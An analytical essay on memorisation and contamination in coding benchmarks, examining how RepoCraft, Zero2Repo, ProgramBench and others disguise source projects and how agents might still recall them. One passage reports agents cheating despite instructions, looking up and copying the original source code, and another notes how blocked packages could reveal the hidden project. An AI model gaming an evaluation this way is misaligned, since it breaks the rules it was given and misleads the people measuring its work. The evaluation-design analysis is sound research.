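RepoCraft's comparisons are more convincing when both frameworks use the same model. With o3-mini, ZeroRepo passed 69.7% of the tests and Paper2Code, which follows a fixed sequence of planning and coding steps, passed 6.0%. Both had the same memory of scikit-learn to draw on, so at first sight memory can't explain the difference.

To see when this argument works, let *K* be the share of tasks that a framework gets the model to solve by working them out, and *R* the share that the model solves only through recall. If recall adds the same amount under frameworks A and B, it cancels:

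score(A) − score(B) = (*K*ₐ + *R*) − (*K*ᵦ + *R*) = *K*ₐ − *K*ᵦ

But if one framework brings out more of the model's memory than the other, then

score(A) − score(B) = (*K*ₐ − *K*ᵦ) + (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)

and the second bracket can be large. Suppose a model remembers how to write 60 of the 100 functions in a library and can't work out any of the others. Framework A asks for all 100, one at a time, and gets 60 that work. Framework B tells the model to write the library and accepts whatever it produces. The model stops after 20 functions, of which it remembers 12. A wins by 60 to 12, but only because it asked more questions.

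ZeroRepo could easily benefit in this way. In every round, it prompts the model to identify capabilities missing from a "production-grade" project, given the project's real-world purpose and what people in its field would expect. For MLKit-Py, a good answer would closely resemble scikit-learn's table of contents. When the researchers removed the feature tree, ZeroRepo still covered 87.2% of scikit-learn's categories after 30 rounds and 97.9% after 40. So o3-mini could supply almost all the categories from its own knowledge, given enough rounds.

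The rivals had some opportunity to do the same. After each round, the command-line assistants received a standard prompt about whether the project lacked any features. But many of them stopped early. Codex CLI added nothing after four or five rounds, and OpenHands with o3-mini wrote an average of 292 lines, which leaves little room for recall.

ZeroRepo's lead is still meaningful, because getting more than a thousand features to work together takes more than remembering them. But researchers would have to compare the frameworks on projects the model has never seen to find out how much of the lead would carry over to unfamiliar software.

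### Why "novelty" does not mean original code

RepoCraft also gives each system a *novelty* score, which might seem to answer the worry about copying. It is the share of generated features that match none of the categories from the real project's documentation:

novelty = features outside every reference category ÷ all generated features

ZeroRepo scored 13.6% with o3-mini, compared with 6.7% for Claude Code. The score depends on which features a library has, not where their code came from. Ridge regression would count as ordinary whether an agent copied it word for word from scikit-learn or worked it out from a textbook. A forecasting method copied from another library could count as novel. One of the paper's own examples is "forecasting with Prophet", which uses an existing open-source tool.

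Some of the features counted as novel already exist in the source project. For StatModeler, Luo and colleagues cite vector autoregression, which forecasts several related time series together, and the Cox proportional hazards model, which analyses the time until an event such as death or equipment failure, but the real statsmodels has both. A model that had memorized statsmodels could therefore have scored points for novelty by reproducing parts of it.

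The novelty score is also unstable. For TableKit, the detailed results give ZeroRepo a novelty of 21.1%, but human annotators put it at 0.8%. For MLKit-Py, one table lists 54 novel features out of 1,258, and another lists 99 out of the same total. Luo and colleagues say that novel features may or may not be useful, and recommend reading the score together with accuracy. Even together, the two scores can't show whether correct code is original or copied.

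### Repo0's revised descriptions

Chen, Teng and colleagues used RepoCraft in *Repo0* (August 2026) to test a new framework for generating codebases. They kept the six paraphrased names but changed the descriptions. Two software engineers removed clues to the folder structure and architecture, along with details of individual functions' interfaces, without changing what the software had to do.

They did this so that agents would have to design the architecture themselves, and not specifically to reduce leakage. But the same details can work as cues. A description that says a web framework should keep its database models in `models.py` and its page logic in `views.py` is telling the agent how to organise the code, and also more or less telling it that the framework is Django. (This example is invented.)

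The edits imply that the earlier descriptions contained details of this kind, which would make them longer than the entries in RepoCraft's appendix. However, the engineers may not have started from the briefs that agents received in 2025. Chen, Teng and colleagues credit the original descriptions to *Closing the Loop*, a later paper by the Microsoft group (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that used RepoCraft for another purpose.

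That study tested how well different summaries of a codebase preserve what it does. Agents rebuilt the six projects from either the official documentation of their functions or a planning graph that software had extracted from the real code. With GPT-5-mini, they passed 52.6% of the tests using the documentation and 86.0% using the graph. Because these agents were supposed to have detailed information about the originals, there was little reason to disguise the projects. An agent reading the pandas documentation would hardly be misled by a paraphrased name. If the two engineers began with material like this, they had to remove a great deal of identifying detail from it.

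*Repo0* gives an example of the revised text, a description of StatModeler that covers regression, generalised linear models, time series, statistical tests, and ways to load data, save results, and check how well a model fits. The framework extracted 39 main requirements from this description and divided them into 92 smaller ones. The revised brief still gives quite a lot of detail about what to build, so an agent has less need to guess what statsmodels contains.

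The framework, also called Repo0, turns these requirements into a set of components. It then splits components that do too many unrelated things and merges those that overlap, and starts writing code only when no more changes of this kind are needed. For comparison, Chen, Teng and colleagues used the planning method from ZeroRepo, and gave both frameworks the same procedure for writing, testing and repairing code. To keep a model from favouring its own work, GPT-5 mini helped grade the code from DeepSeek V3.2 and vice versa. These are the pass rates for the three projects in the main paper:

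| Model and planning method | requests | statsmodels | django |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, ZeroRepo's planning | 31.5% | 77.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, Repo0 | 51.0% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ZeroRepo's planning | 61.6% | 39.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Repo0 | 78.1% | 69.0% | 74.1% |

This comparison is fairer than the one between ZeroRepo and Claude Code because the model, brief and coding procedure are the same and only the planning differs. But it doesn't rule out a difference in recall. Before planning any code, Repo0 prompts the model to describe each requirement as fully as possible, including its inputs, outputs, interfaces and errors. For a requirement such as keeping a user logged in across several web requests, the model might work out these details or recall how the requests library handles them.

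The effect of the revised descriptions on scores is unknown, because Chen, Teng and colleagues report no run of the same framework on both the old and the revised descriptions. In the 2025 results, ZeroRepo with o3-mini passed 64.0% of the tests for requests, about twice its later score with GPT-5 mini, and 74.1% for Django, about one and a half times its later score. These drops look like the effect of removing useful hints, but the statsmodels score barely moved, from 76.4% to 77.9%, and the model, the coding procedure and the grading models had all changed as well. The grader may also have become more reliable, since the original code for these three projects now passed between 94% and 96% of the tests.

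## How do other rebuild-from-scratch benchmarks hide the source project?

RepoCraft can rename a project without first changing its tests, because its grader searches the agent's code for matching functions and then rewrites each test to call them. Other rebuild-from-scratch benchmarks run fixed tests that usually call the software by name, so they have to either keep the real names or change them everywhere.

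### Why the names have to agree

Suppose a brief asks for a TOML reader called Tomlparse, but the hidden tests come unchanged from the real project, tomli. A test file would begin with something like `import tomli`. The agent has named its package `tomlparse`, so the import fails and every test in the file fails too, however good the code is. Names inside the package can cause the same problem. A test that expects `TOMLDecodeError` fails if the agent's code raises `ParseError`. Tests of a command-line tool also depend on the names of the command and its options.

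A new name therefore has to appear in the brief, the interface contract and the tests, and in the solution that the benchmark maker uses to check the tests. (Renaming inside an existing codebase, for an issue-fixing task, raises the same problem on a larger scale.)

Some benchmarks keep the real names, which avoids the work of disguising them. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) has agents rebuild 104 Python libraries and grades the results with each project's original test suite, so the brief has to give the real names. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does much the same with 54 Python libraries, but its agents start from a skeleton of the real project with the function bodies removed, rather than from an empty workspace. The prompt tells the agent not to change the names of functions or classes, because the tests may refer to them.

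Names matter less if the tests only compare what two programs print. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a working copy of a command-line program, such as the database SQLite, and its documentation. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents rewrite a library in a different programming language and compares the output of the two versions. Both teams could have disguised their projects fairly easily, but they left the real identities visible and relied on other defences.

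### How Zero2Repo changes every name

Zero2Repo, released in October 2026, bases each of its 17 tasks on one fixed version of an open-source project that has a working installation procedure and an existing test suite. Language models write the brief and the interface contract from the project's code, documentation and tests. They keep an implementation detail only if it defines an interface or constrains how the software is built.

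The models also rewrite the project's tests to call only what the contract lists, so the tests no longer depend on private helper functions or the original file layout. The tests get their expected answers without calling the agent's code. For example, a test of digital signatures calculates the correct signature separately and compares it with the one the agent's code produces.

Yang, Shi and colleagues replace the identifying names and links, and update the tests to match any change to the interface. Each task has a list of sensitive terms, and software scans for any that remain. The scan respects "identifier boundaries", which presumably means it matches only whole names, so it would flag "click" in `click.command` but not in "clicked".

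A scan like this finds only the terms on its list. The brief for Tomlparse illustrates its decimal converter with a key called `precision-matters`, set to 0.982492. That example seems to come from tomli's README. A model trained on the README many times might well recognise it, but nobody would think to list it as a sensitive term.

The researchers check for consistency by adapting the real project's code to the new names and running it against the full hidden test suite. If a test still imports `tomli`, the adapted code fails, exposing the mistake. Further checks compare the names in the brief, the contract and the tests. The suite must also reject deliberately broken solutions, such as an empty workspace or a correct program with a fault added. In each round of validation, a coding agent attempts the task and reviewers examine the run. The first 11 tasks each needed one to four rounds.

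### How far the new names depart from the old

| Source project | Name in Zero2Repo | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| tomli | Tomlparse | Reading TOML configuration files |
| python-dotenv | python-envfile | Loading settings from `.env` files |
| js-yaml | ymlcodec | Reading and writing YAML files |
| itsdangerous | Signtoken | Signing data to reveal tampering |
| Click | Optlyn | Building command-line tools |
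| NLTK | Lingora | Processing human language |

"Optlyn" and "Lingora" share almost nothing with the original names. "Python-envfile" keeps half of the old name and paraphrases the rest. But a more inventive name wouldn't have hidden much, because the brief still has to specify that the software reads `.env` files, and "dotenv" is how people pronounce `.env`. "Tomlparse" has the same limitation, and its contract also keeps the error name `TOMLDecodeError`, which tomli uses.

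SDDBench, a benchmark described in *Skeleton Coding* (2026), also renames packages and rephrases their descriptions. Click becomes CLIForge, itsdangerous becomes cryptoseal, and statsmodels becomes StatWeaver (RepoCraft calls it StatModeler). All these names describe what the software does, which helps the agent but also narrows down which project it could be. For example, a model asked to name a Python command-line framework would probably mention Click early on. *Skeleton Coding* acknowledges that the new names reduce explicit cues without ruling out contamination.

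### Keeping the original out of reach

An agent that recognises Optlyn as Click could install Click and copy its code. Zero2Repo tries to prevent this by blocking code-hosting sites and installation of the original package. After submission, a scan rejects any code that imports the original, and the agent gets one chance to fix it without learning anything about the hidden tests. Grading runs in a fresh container with no network access and without any packages the agent installed outside its workspace.

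Blocking a package could confirm an agent's guess about the source project. If an agent building Optlyn tries to install Click and finds that only this package is blocked, it can infer that it is rebuilding Click. Yang, Shi and colleagues don't report any case of this. Their reviews found a task whose programming tools included a copy of the original project, which an agent could have used to check its answers. They don't name the task, but Tomlparse would fit, because recent versions of Python include a TOML reader based on tomli.

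The barriers need lists of real package names, which the researchers distribute privately so that the release doesn't include a direct key to the renamed projects. But their paper includes a table of all 17 pairs of real and changed names. That table almost certainly wasn't in the training data of the models they tested, but it may be in the training data of later models. The release also includes the hidden tests.

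The other benchmarks vary widely in what they block. Ding and colleagues add no restrictions, and the main agent program they use includes a web browser. Zhao and colleagues block the original GitHub repositories but allow general searches, such as how to draw a radar chart. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) erases the project's version history, blocks the usual ways of downloading the source, and flags commands that contain something close to the real package's name.

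ProgramBench has the strictest rules. Its makers adopted them after an early trial in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project a program came from, then copied the source code from GitHub. A program's help text often makes the project easy to identify. Yang, Lieret and colleagues later gave four models full internet access but told them not to cheat, and had nine AI judges review each run. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the cheating was looking up source code.

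These percentages are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three models that cheated most. They often disagreed about whether an agent may read the code of other libraries that the project uses. The researchers gave up on policing agents' internet use and cut off access. They also set the program's file permissions so that agents can run it but not read it, and wiped the version history, which can contain the project's address. In the prompt, they instruct agents to work from the program's behaviour "even if you recognize what the executable is". These measures address copying, but they can't stop an agent from remembering the project.

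### Do agents do better on the well-known projects?

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on Zero2Repo, with one run per task. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex did best, solving 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14, and the two weakest combinations solved one each. None of the combinations solved NAVFILTER, a navigation library in C.

Zero2Repo's all-or-nothing scoring makes small errors costly. If an agent has the same independent chance *p* of passing each of *n* tests, then

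chance of solving the task = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.999, the chance of passing every test is about 74% for 300 tests and 61% for 500. The best combination failed its version of js-yaml because it missed two of the 507 tests. Remembering one obscure rule of the original could therefore let an agent pass a task it would otherwise fail, though an agent that reads carefully should find the same rule in the brief.

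The researchers deliberately took the first 11 tasks from widely used, long-established projects that models have very likely seen in training. They wanted to know whether agents could rebuild such projects in full. Adding up their results for each task gives the following success rates, where each run is one combination's attempt at one task:

| Tasks | Python | Other languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
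| First 11 | 86 of 144 runs (60%) | 14 of 54 (26%) | 100 of 198 (51%) |
| Remaining six | 1 of 18 (6%) | 33 of 90 (37%) | 34 of 108 (31%) |

Overall, agents did much better on the first 11 tasks, as they would if memory helped. But eight of those 11 are in Python, compared with one of the other six, and that one also has JavaScript components. In the other languages, agents did worse on the famous projects.

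That reversal isn't good evidence against memory either, because it compares only three famous projects with five others, and the tasks vary too much in difficulty. Two combinations rebuilt Click and three rebuilt NLTK, both very well known, while 13 rebuilt zroar, a library in the less common language Zig. The tasks also differ in size and subject, and nobody has measured how hard they would be for a model that had never seen any of the projects.

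Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that neutral names don't prevent recognition or recall, and they think scores on the first 11 are probably higher than they would be on unseen projects. They report no runs under the real names, so Zero2Repo, like RepoCraft, gives no estimate of how much its renaming affects scores.

### When the agent knows the real names

The briefs in NL2Repo-Bench average about 18,800 tokens. They describe each class and function by its real name and reproduce the original file layout, apart from the tests, so a model that remembers the project can recognize it. To reflect current coding practices, the benchmark accepts only projects created or updated in the past three years, but an old project with a recent update qualifies.

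In December 2025, the best agent passed an average of 40.2% of each project's tests. By November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reported 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6-sol. Some of this rise surely reflects better agents. But the benchmark's original set-up used real names and original tests and didn't limit browsing, so the scores alone can't show how much is due to skill rather than memory or lookup.

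One of the benchmark's experiments suggests how much knowing the hidden tests could help. When Ding and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the tests while it worked, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects it rebuilt perfectly rose from three to 18. A model that had to rely on its memory of the tests would probably gain less, since that memory would be imperfect, but it might also remember the source code.

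For Commit0, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each function written by Claude overlapped with the original, a comparison missing from RepoCraft. They used runs of ten tokens, while Liang and colleagues later did a similar analysis with runs of five. Most functions either matched the original completely or were very different from it, and short functions were more likely to match. Zhao and colleagues concluded that memorisation was not a major factor, because the model still failed most of the tests.

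That was a fair conclusion in 2024, when their agent passed at most 29% of the tests on the 16 easier libraries. It would not apply to a model that passes most of them. The overlap measure would also miss loosely remembered code and count as overlap short functions that many programmers would write the same way.

### Changing the programming language

RepoZero keeps the original names and tries to make memorised code less useful. It has 400 Python-to-JavaScript tasks and 200 tasks that convert C or C++ to Rust. In a Python task, the agent sees a short program that uses the original library, along with four example inputs and outputs. It must write JavaScript versions of both the program and the library, and the output must match exactly. The agent may not use outside packages or call Python.

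The short program has to import the library, so the agent can read its name. The agent can't submit the Python code from memory, but it could translate that code, which is much easier than designing the library from scratch. It may also have seen a JavaScript version in training, since popular Python libraries often have one. The query language JMESPath, for example, has official versions in both languages.

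The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 54.7% of the Python tasks and 47.6% of the C and C++ tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test agents on rebuilding the same libraries in their original language, so the results don't show how much switching languages reduces the benefit of remembering the original code.

ProgramBench comes closer to testing this. Its agents normally choose the programming language, but in one experiment Yang, Lieret and colleagues required them to use a different language from the original project's. If models were mainly reproducing memorized code, all their scores should have fallen. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models barely changed.

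The result is hard to interpret. Models had already picked a different language in half of the ordinary runs, so the new rule changed little for those. The rule also raised Python's share of runs from 36% to 51%, and some models may write better Python. The drop for the two Claude models could mean that they had been using memorised code or that they are weaker in the languages they had to switch to.

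The programs that models wrote suggest they weren't copying whole projects. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The typical solution had three files, while the original had 15. A model could still have remembered individual algorithms and packed them into fewer files.

Extra training can raise a model's scores on these benchmarks without showing it more of their projects, as Zhu and colleagues found for SWE-bench Verified. In *MINDFORGE* (2026), Chen, Chang and colleagues trained the openly available model Qwen3.6-27B on about 1,000 recorded sessions in which a stronger model rebuilt other programs. They found no overlap between those programs and the projects in RepoZero. With internet access disabled, the model's score on RepoZero's C and C++ tasks rose from 47% to 78%, and its average on ProgramBench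 rose from 38.0% to 49.5%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from persistence. On ProgramBench, the trained model used its tools 373 times per task, up from 174, and was much more likely to edit its code after a command failed. But longer runs, like ZeroRepo's repeated prompts, also give a model more chances to recall code from pretraining, which could explain part of the gain.

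## Can a model recognise a project from a reworded description?

A model can probably recognise a well-known project from a reworded description, because the description still has to specify what the software does, and few projects do exactly the same things. RepoCraft's makers report no test of whether models can name the disguised projects, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions, such as whether models can restore the original names in disguised code.

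### How a description identifies a project

One Zero2Repo task, httpwire, is a state machine for HTTP/1.1, a protocol that web browsers and servers use to exchange messages. Many Python libraries handle HTTP, but most of them also send requests or run a server. The source project, h11, only tracks the state of the exchange and leaves sending and receiving to other software. Few libraries work this way, and h11 is probably the best known of them, so a programmer who knows Python's networking libraries could name it from a one-sentence description.

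A full brief contains far more than that. The 17 briefs that Yang, Shi and colleagues released cover 138 features, about eight each, and describe normal use, boundary conditions and failures for every feature. Ten yes-or-no details would be enough to pick one library out of 1,000 if each was true of half the libraries and unrelated to the others, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real details overlap (a library with nested commands usually has help pages too), so identifying a library takes more than ten, but a brief has plenty.

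Popularity then helps the model choose among the libraries that still fit. Suppose a training set contains a million passages about 1,000 Python libraries. Fifty of the libraries are for building command-line programs, 25 of those define commands by marking ordinary functions, and five of the 25 also support nested commands and shell completion. If a brief describes all of these features, only those five libraries fit it. One of them, library A, is the subject of 9,600 passages, and the other four are the subject of 100 each.

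If the model expects projects in proportion to how often it has read about them, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the brief describes A:

P(A | brief) = P(brief | A) · P(A) ÷ Σ P(brief | *i*) · P(*i*)

P(A) is A's share of the passages, P(brief | A) is the chance that someone describing A would write this brief, and the sum runs over all 1,000 libraries. The 995 libraries that don't fit the brief add nothing to the sum. If the brief fits the remaining five equally well, the probability that it describes A is 9,600 ÷ 10,000, or 96%, up from just under 1% before the model read the brief.

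Popularity can outweigh a better fit. If the brief suits library B ten times as well as A, the probability of A is still 9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 1,000 + 300), or about 88%, so a model would tend to guess A even when B was the real source. Language models don't literally do this calculation, and their guesses won't follow training frequency exactly. But benchmark makers mostly choose popular projects, so a bias towards popular answers will usually help a model guess right.

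### What anonymity costs

The details that identify a project are often requirements, so making the brief vaguer can remove information the agent needs. Zero2Repo's Hrefparse task is to write a C++ parser for web addresses that follows the WHATWG standard, the one browsers use. Mentioning the standard is a strong hint, because the source project, ada-url, is a well-known implementation of it. But if the brief doesn't mention it, an agent can't tell how to handle an address like `http://example.com\docs`. The WHATWG rules treat the backslash as a forward slash, whereas an older internet standard doesn't allow it.

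If the hidden tests still cover requirements that a vaguer brief leaves out, the rewording gives a *greater* advantage to agents that remember the project. An agent that recognises ada-url can fill in the missing rule, while other agents have to guess. The Django task with the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter had this fault. Deleting the tests along with the requirement keeps the task fair but makes it smaller, so its scores can't be compared with those on the full version.

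Names are much easier to change than behaviour. Renaming Tomlparse's `parse_float` option to `decimal_reader` throughout the task would not change how hard the work is. But the agent would still have to build a TOML reader that accepts a custom converter for decimal numbers, and few projects fit that description, so a model might still recognise the project.

At the other extreme, ProgramBench leaves projects identifiable so that agents can have complete information about how the program behaves. Agents can run the original program whenever they are unsure what it does. Yang, Lieret and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation.

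### Restoring names in disguised code

Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested whether models can work out the original names in code. They ran 51 recent Java projects through three obfuscators, tools that companies use to make their software harder to copy. The obfuscators replaced each project's own class, method and field names with meaningless ones such as `a` or `g`, but left the names of outside libraries readable. A model then saw one method at a time, with a list of the replaced names, and proposed a new name for each. These are the shares of names that each model restored exactly:

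| Model | Method alone | With its whole class and the methods that call it or that it calls |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.9% | 16.4% |

Fields, which hold an object's data, were the easiest to name. DeepSeek restored 32.9% of their names when a search tool also supplied related code from the project. Exact matching is strict, and some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. For example, one model wrote `getResource` where the original had `getURL`.

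Queyrut and colleagues point out that a model can get a name right either by working out what the code does or by remembering the original. To limit the role of memory, they chose projects that appeared on GitHub from August 2025 onward, too late for Qwen and OLMo to have trained on them. They also searched OLMo's public training data and removed the methods they found there. DeepSeek's model came out in July 2026 with no stated training cutoff, so it may have seen some of the projects. Its lead could come from memory or from being the strongest of the three models.

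The results for Qwen and OLMo are therefore best read as a baseline for unfamiliar code. They don't show that disguising a famous project would work equally well. If the two models restored 40% of the names in a disguised copy of a famous Java library, memory would be the most likely explanation, but the study didn't include such a library. A model also doesn't need to restore many names to recognise a project, since one as unusual as sympy's `kernS` might be enough.

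An older tool called Anti-ProGuard relies purely on lookup. It compares disguised code with a database of known apps and copies the names from any match. With 1,684 Android apps in the database, it restored none of the names in new projects exactly.

### What survives rewording

Research on reworded benchmarks began with the opposite problem, in which the *training data* contains a reworded copy of the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rewrote HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems, with different names, coding styles and implementations. They then trained the openly available model CodeLlama 13B further on the rewritten problems, and its score on the original problems rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. GPT-4, then one of the best models, scored 67.0%.

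The usual filters for removing test questions from training data did not catch the rewritten items. A filter that looked for shared runs of ten words missed all of them. A two-step method worked better. It first finds the training items closest in meaning to each test item, then has GPT-4 judge whether they are the same problem. In a sample of StarCoder's training data, this method found reworded versions of 26 of the 164 test problems. It found 21 more in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, so a developer can leak a benchmark into training data without copying it.

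The benefit shrank as the copies became less like the original. Training on the unaltered test set raised the score to 100%, but training on the problems translated into C raised it only to 48.2%. The experiment suggests that what a model learns from code isn't tied to the exact wording. However, it was an extreme case, because the model was trained specifically on the test items, whereas a benchmark's source project is a tiny part of the data used in pretraining. It also doesn't measure how well a model that has read scikit-learn's documentation recognises "MLKit-Py", because the training text was reworded and the test was not.

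Later work found the same thing without planting any test items. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions that a model reproduces in different words. They studied four open models, comparing each with an earlier or less trained version that had not yet had the training under study. Both versions received a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had to write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original function and the two attempts on about ten inputs and calculated

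functional similarity = inputs that give identical results ÷ all inputs tried

A function counted as functionally memorised if the fully trained model's attempt scored at least 0.8, the other version's attempt scored below 0.8, and the text of the fully trained model's attempt differed substantially from the original. Depending on the model and the dataset, 0.3–3.4% of functions met all three conditions. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent flagged by running the code.

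Some of these functions may reflect skill instead of memory, because the later version of a model has had more training of every kind and may program better. The method can also miss memorised code, because it can't detect anything that both versions remember, and some of the code was already in the earlier version's training data. The researchers also found that functional memorisation was associated with having many similar variants of a function in the training data. This is a particular concern for popular projects, because people often copy and adapt their code.

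### How to test for recognition

The direct way to find out whether a model recognises a project is to ask it. A tester would give the model the exact brief that agents receive, in a fresh session without web access, and ask which existing project it most likely describes. The model should be allowed to answer that there is no such project, and should state its confidence. Answers vary from run to run, so the tester would repeat the question perhaps 20 times for each brief. This has to be done separately from the building task, because the question would make an agent think about where its brief came from even if it would never have done so otherwise.

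The test also needs briefs for invented projects, of the same style and length, to measure how often the model names a real project from the subject alone. Suppose a model names pandas in 18 of 20 runs on the brief for TableKit, and in 14 of 20 on a brief for an invented table library with very different features. Most of the 18 correct answers would then come from a tendency to name pandas for any table library, and only a few from the details of the brief.

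That habit still matters for leakage, because a model that guesses pandas can draw on its memory of pandas, whatever prompted the guess. But the control shows the benchmark maker whether more rewording is likely to help. If almost any brief for a table library leads the model to guess pandas, more rewording won't help, and the benchmark needs a different source project. If the invented brief rarely leads to that guess, the benchmark maker can delete one detail at a time from the real brief and see which deletion lowers the number of correct answers. For TableKit, the first detail to delete would be "DataFrame, Series".

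Briefs for real projects released after the model's training cutoff are another useful control. The model shouldn't be able to name these projects, so a correct answer would suggest that the brief contains the name or something close to it.

The other half of the test is to inspect the code that agents write. The best evidence of recall is a distinctive name from the original project that the brief doesn't mention. Names of private helper functions work well, since a brief has no reason to include them. For example, h11 has an internal function called `bytesify`, which turns text into bytes. Another programmer could come up with that name, but an agent that also reproduced several of h11's other private names would almost certainly be remembering the original code.

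Some matches will occur by chance, as the results for Qwen and OLMo on new Java projects show. A tester can estimate how many by giving the same brief to a model whose training cutoff is earlier than the project's first release. A shared mistake is better evidence of recognition, because if the original and the agent's version mishandle the same rare input in the same way, the brief is unlikely to be the reason.

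Comparing the overall structure of the two codebases is less informative, because a program much shorter than the original, like most of those in ProgramBench, can still contain logic the model remembered. Meeus and colleagues detected this kind of recall only by running the code.

### When a model can't name the project

A model that fails to name the source may still remember its code, partly because the same code can exist under several names. Python's built-in TOML reader, `tomllib`, is based on tomli, so a model asked about Tomlparse might well answer "tomllib". A strict tester would mark that wrong, even though the model has identified almost the same code.

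Recall can also begin after the agent has started writing. Suppose an agent doesn't recognise the project from its brief, but the contract requires a function with the signature `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. Once the agent has written that line, its file looks like the start of tomli's parser, and the most likely next line may be the one that follows in tomli. Meeus and colleagues prompted their models similarly, giving them the start of a function without asking where it came from.

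A model that knows a project's name may still be unable to recite anything from it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on a collection of security flaws from well-known C and C++ projects. They gave each model a project's name, the identifier of a recorded change, and the first half of the developer's message describing that change. No model completed any of 100 messages, even approximately, and the same was true of 100 functions when the models received the first half of the code. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete messages, in case its safety training was suppressing its memory, but it still failed.

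Evertz and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the collection had not leaked into the models' training data. It is good evidence that these models had not memorised much of the collection word for word, although a model that could recite 3% of such items would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It is weaker evidence that the models had not been trained on the projects. The researchers found no trace of the projects' pages in the web archives used for GPT-3, but model developers also collect code from other places, as StarCoder2's did from Software Heritage. A model can also learn a lot about a project without being able to complete a developer's sentence. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, models could often identify the file containing a bug without seeing the code.

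Signs of memorisation don't reliably predict success either. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation group METR, agents rebuild 25 existing programs without internet access or the original code. They succeeded on several programs that showed no evidence of memorisation in a screening test, and failed on others that did show evidence. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but doesn't rule out that it contributed. The programs also differ in difficulty, so an agent could have failed on a large program it partly remembered and succeeded on a small one it didn't remember.

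## Do scores fall when wording and names are changed?

Scores on issue-fixing tasks fall by six or seven percentage points when researchers rename everything in the codebase, but barely change when they only reword the issue. The clearest evidence comes from SchrodingerRepo, a framework that Chen and colleagues released in September 2026, because it changes wording and names separately. There is much less evidence about rebuild-from-scratch tasks.

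### What models recalled before seeing any code

Before disguising any tasks, Chen and colleagues tested what models had already memorized from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. A model first received the task's identifier and a few of the general pieces, without the codebase, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked the model's answer for correct details that weren't in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or asked the model for more concrete details.

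For every model, more than 65% of the 500 tasks showed signs of leakage. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or details of the tests. OpenAI's audit did not report comparable figures.

The 18% is better evidence of memorised answers than the 65%, which includes tasks where a model only named an affected file or function. A model that knows Django well can often guess those from part of an issue. The 18% may also include some correct guesses, because some issues contain hints about the fix. Asking the same questions about tasks newer than the models would have shown how often guesses succeed, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

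### Four ways to disguise a task

SchrodingerRepo has four levels, which researchers can apply one at a time or all together.

At Level 1, a language model rewords the issue, changing the order and phrasing and dropping details that don't affect the task. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. Rewording can't hide much, because the codebase stays the same and the issue usually has to keep identifying names such as sympy's `kernS`.

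Level 2 is namespace remapping. Software collects the project's own names, leaving out those that belong to Python or outside libraries. It then splits each name into words and replaces each word with the same substitute throughout, so related names still look related. For example, "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The new names follow Python's conventions, such as capitals for constants, so the result reads like ordinary code.

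Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file. Some orders would break the program. For example, if one class builds on another in the same file, Python has to read the other class first. The software maps these dependencies and picks at random from the orders that satisfy them.

At level 4, a language model rewrites the code around the bug in a substantially different form, with instructions to preserve the code's behaviour and not to fix the bug.

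To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied Levels 3 and 4 only to files or passages that the gold patch changes, whereas Level 2 covers the whole codebase. A bigger effect from Level 2 therefore doesn't show that names matter more than order or coding style in general.

### Translating between the agent and the codebase

The real files keep their original names throughout Level 2, and a translator converts names in both directions while the agent works. Suppose an agent wants to find where the code defines `LedgerSuite`. (The command and paths in this example are illustrative.)

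1. The agent runs `grep -rn "class LedgerSuite" .`, which searches every file for that text.
2. The translator changes `LedgerSuite` to `QuerySet` and runs the command on the real Django code.
3. The search finds the class in `django/db/models/query.py`.
4. The translator disguises both the path and the matching line, so the agent might see `storage_engine/object_models/ledger.py` and `class LedgerSuite`.

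The agent's edits go through the same conversion, so the benchmark's usual tests can grade them. The translator records the substitutions it makes during the session and reverses only those, which should make it less likely to alter an unrelated word the agent writes.

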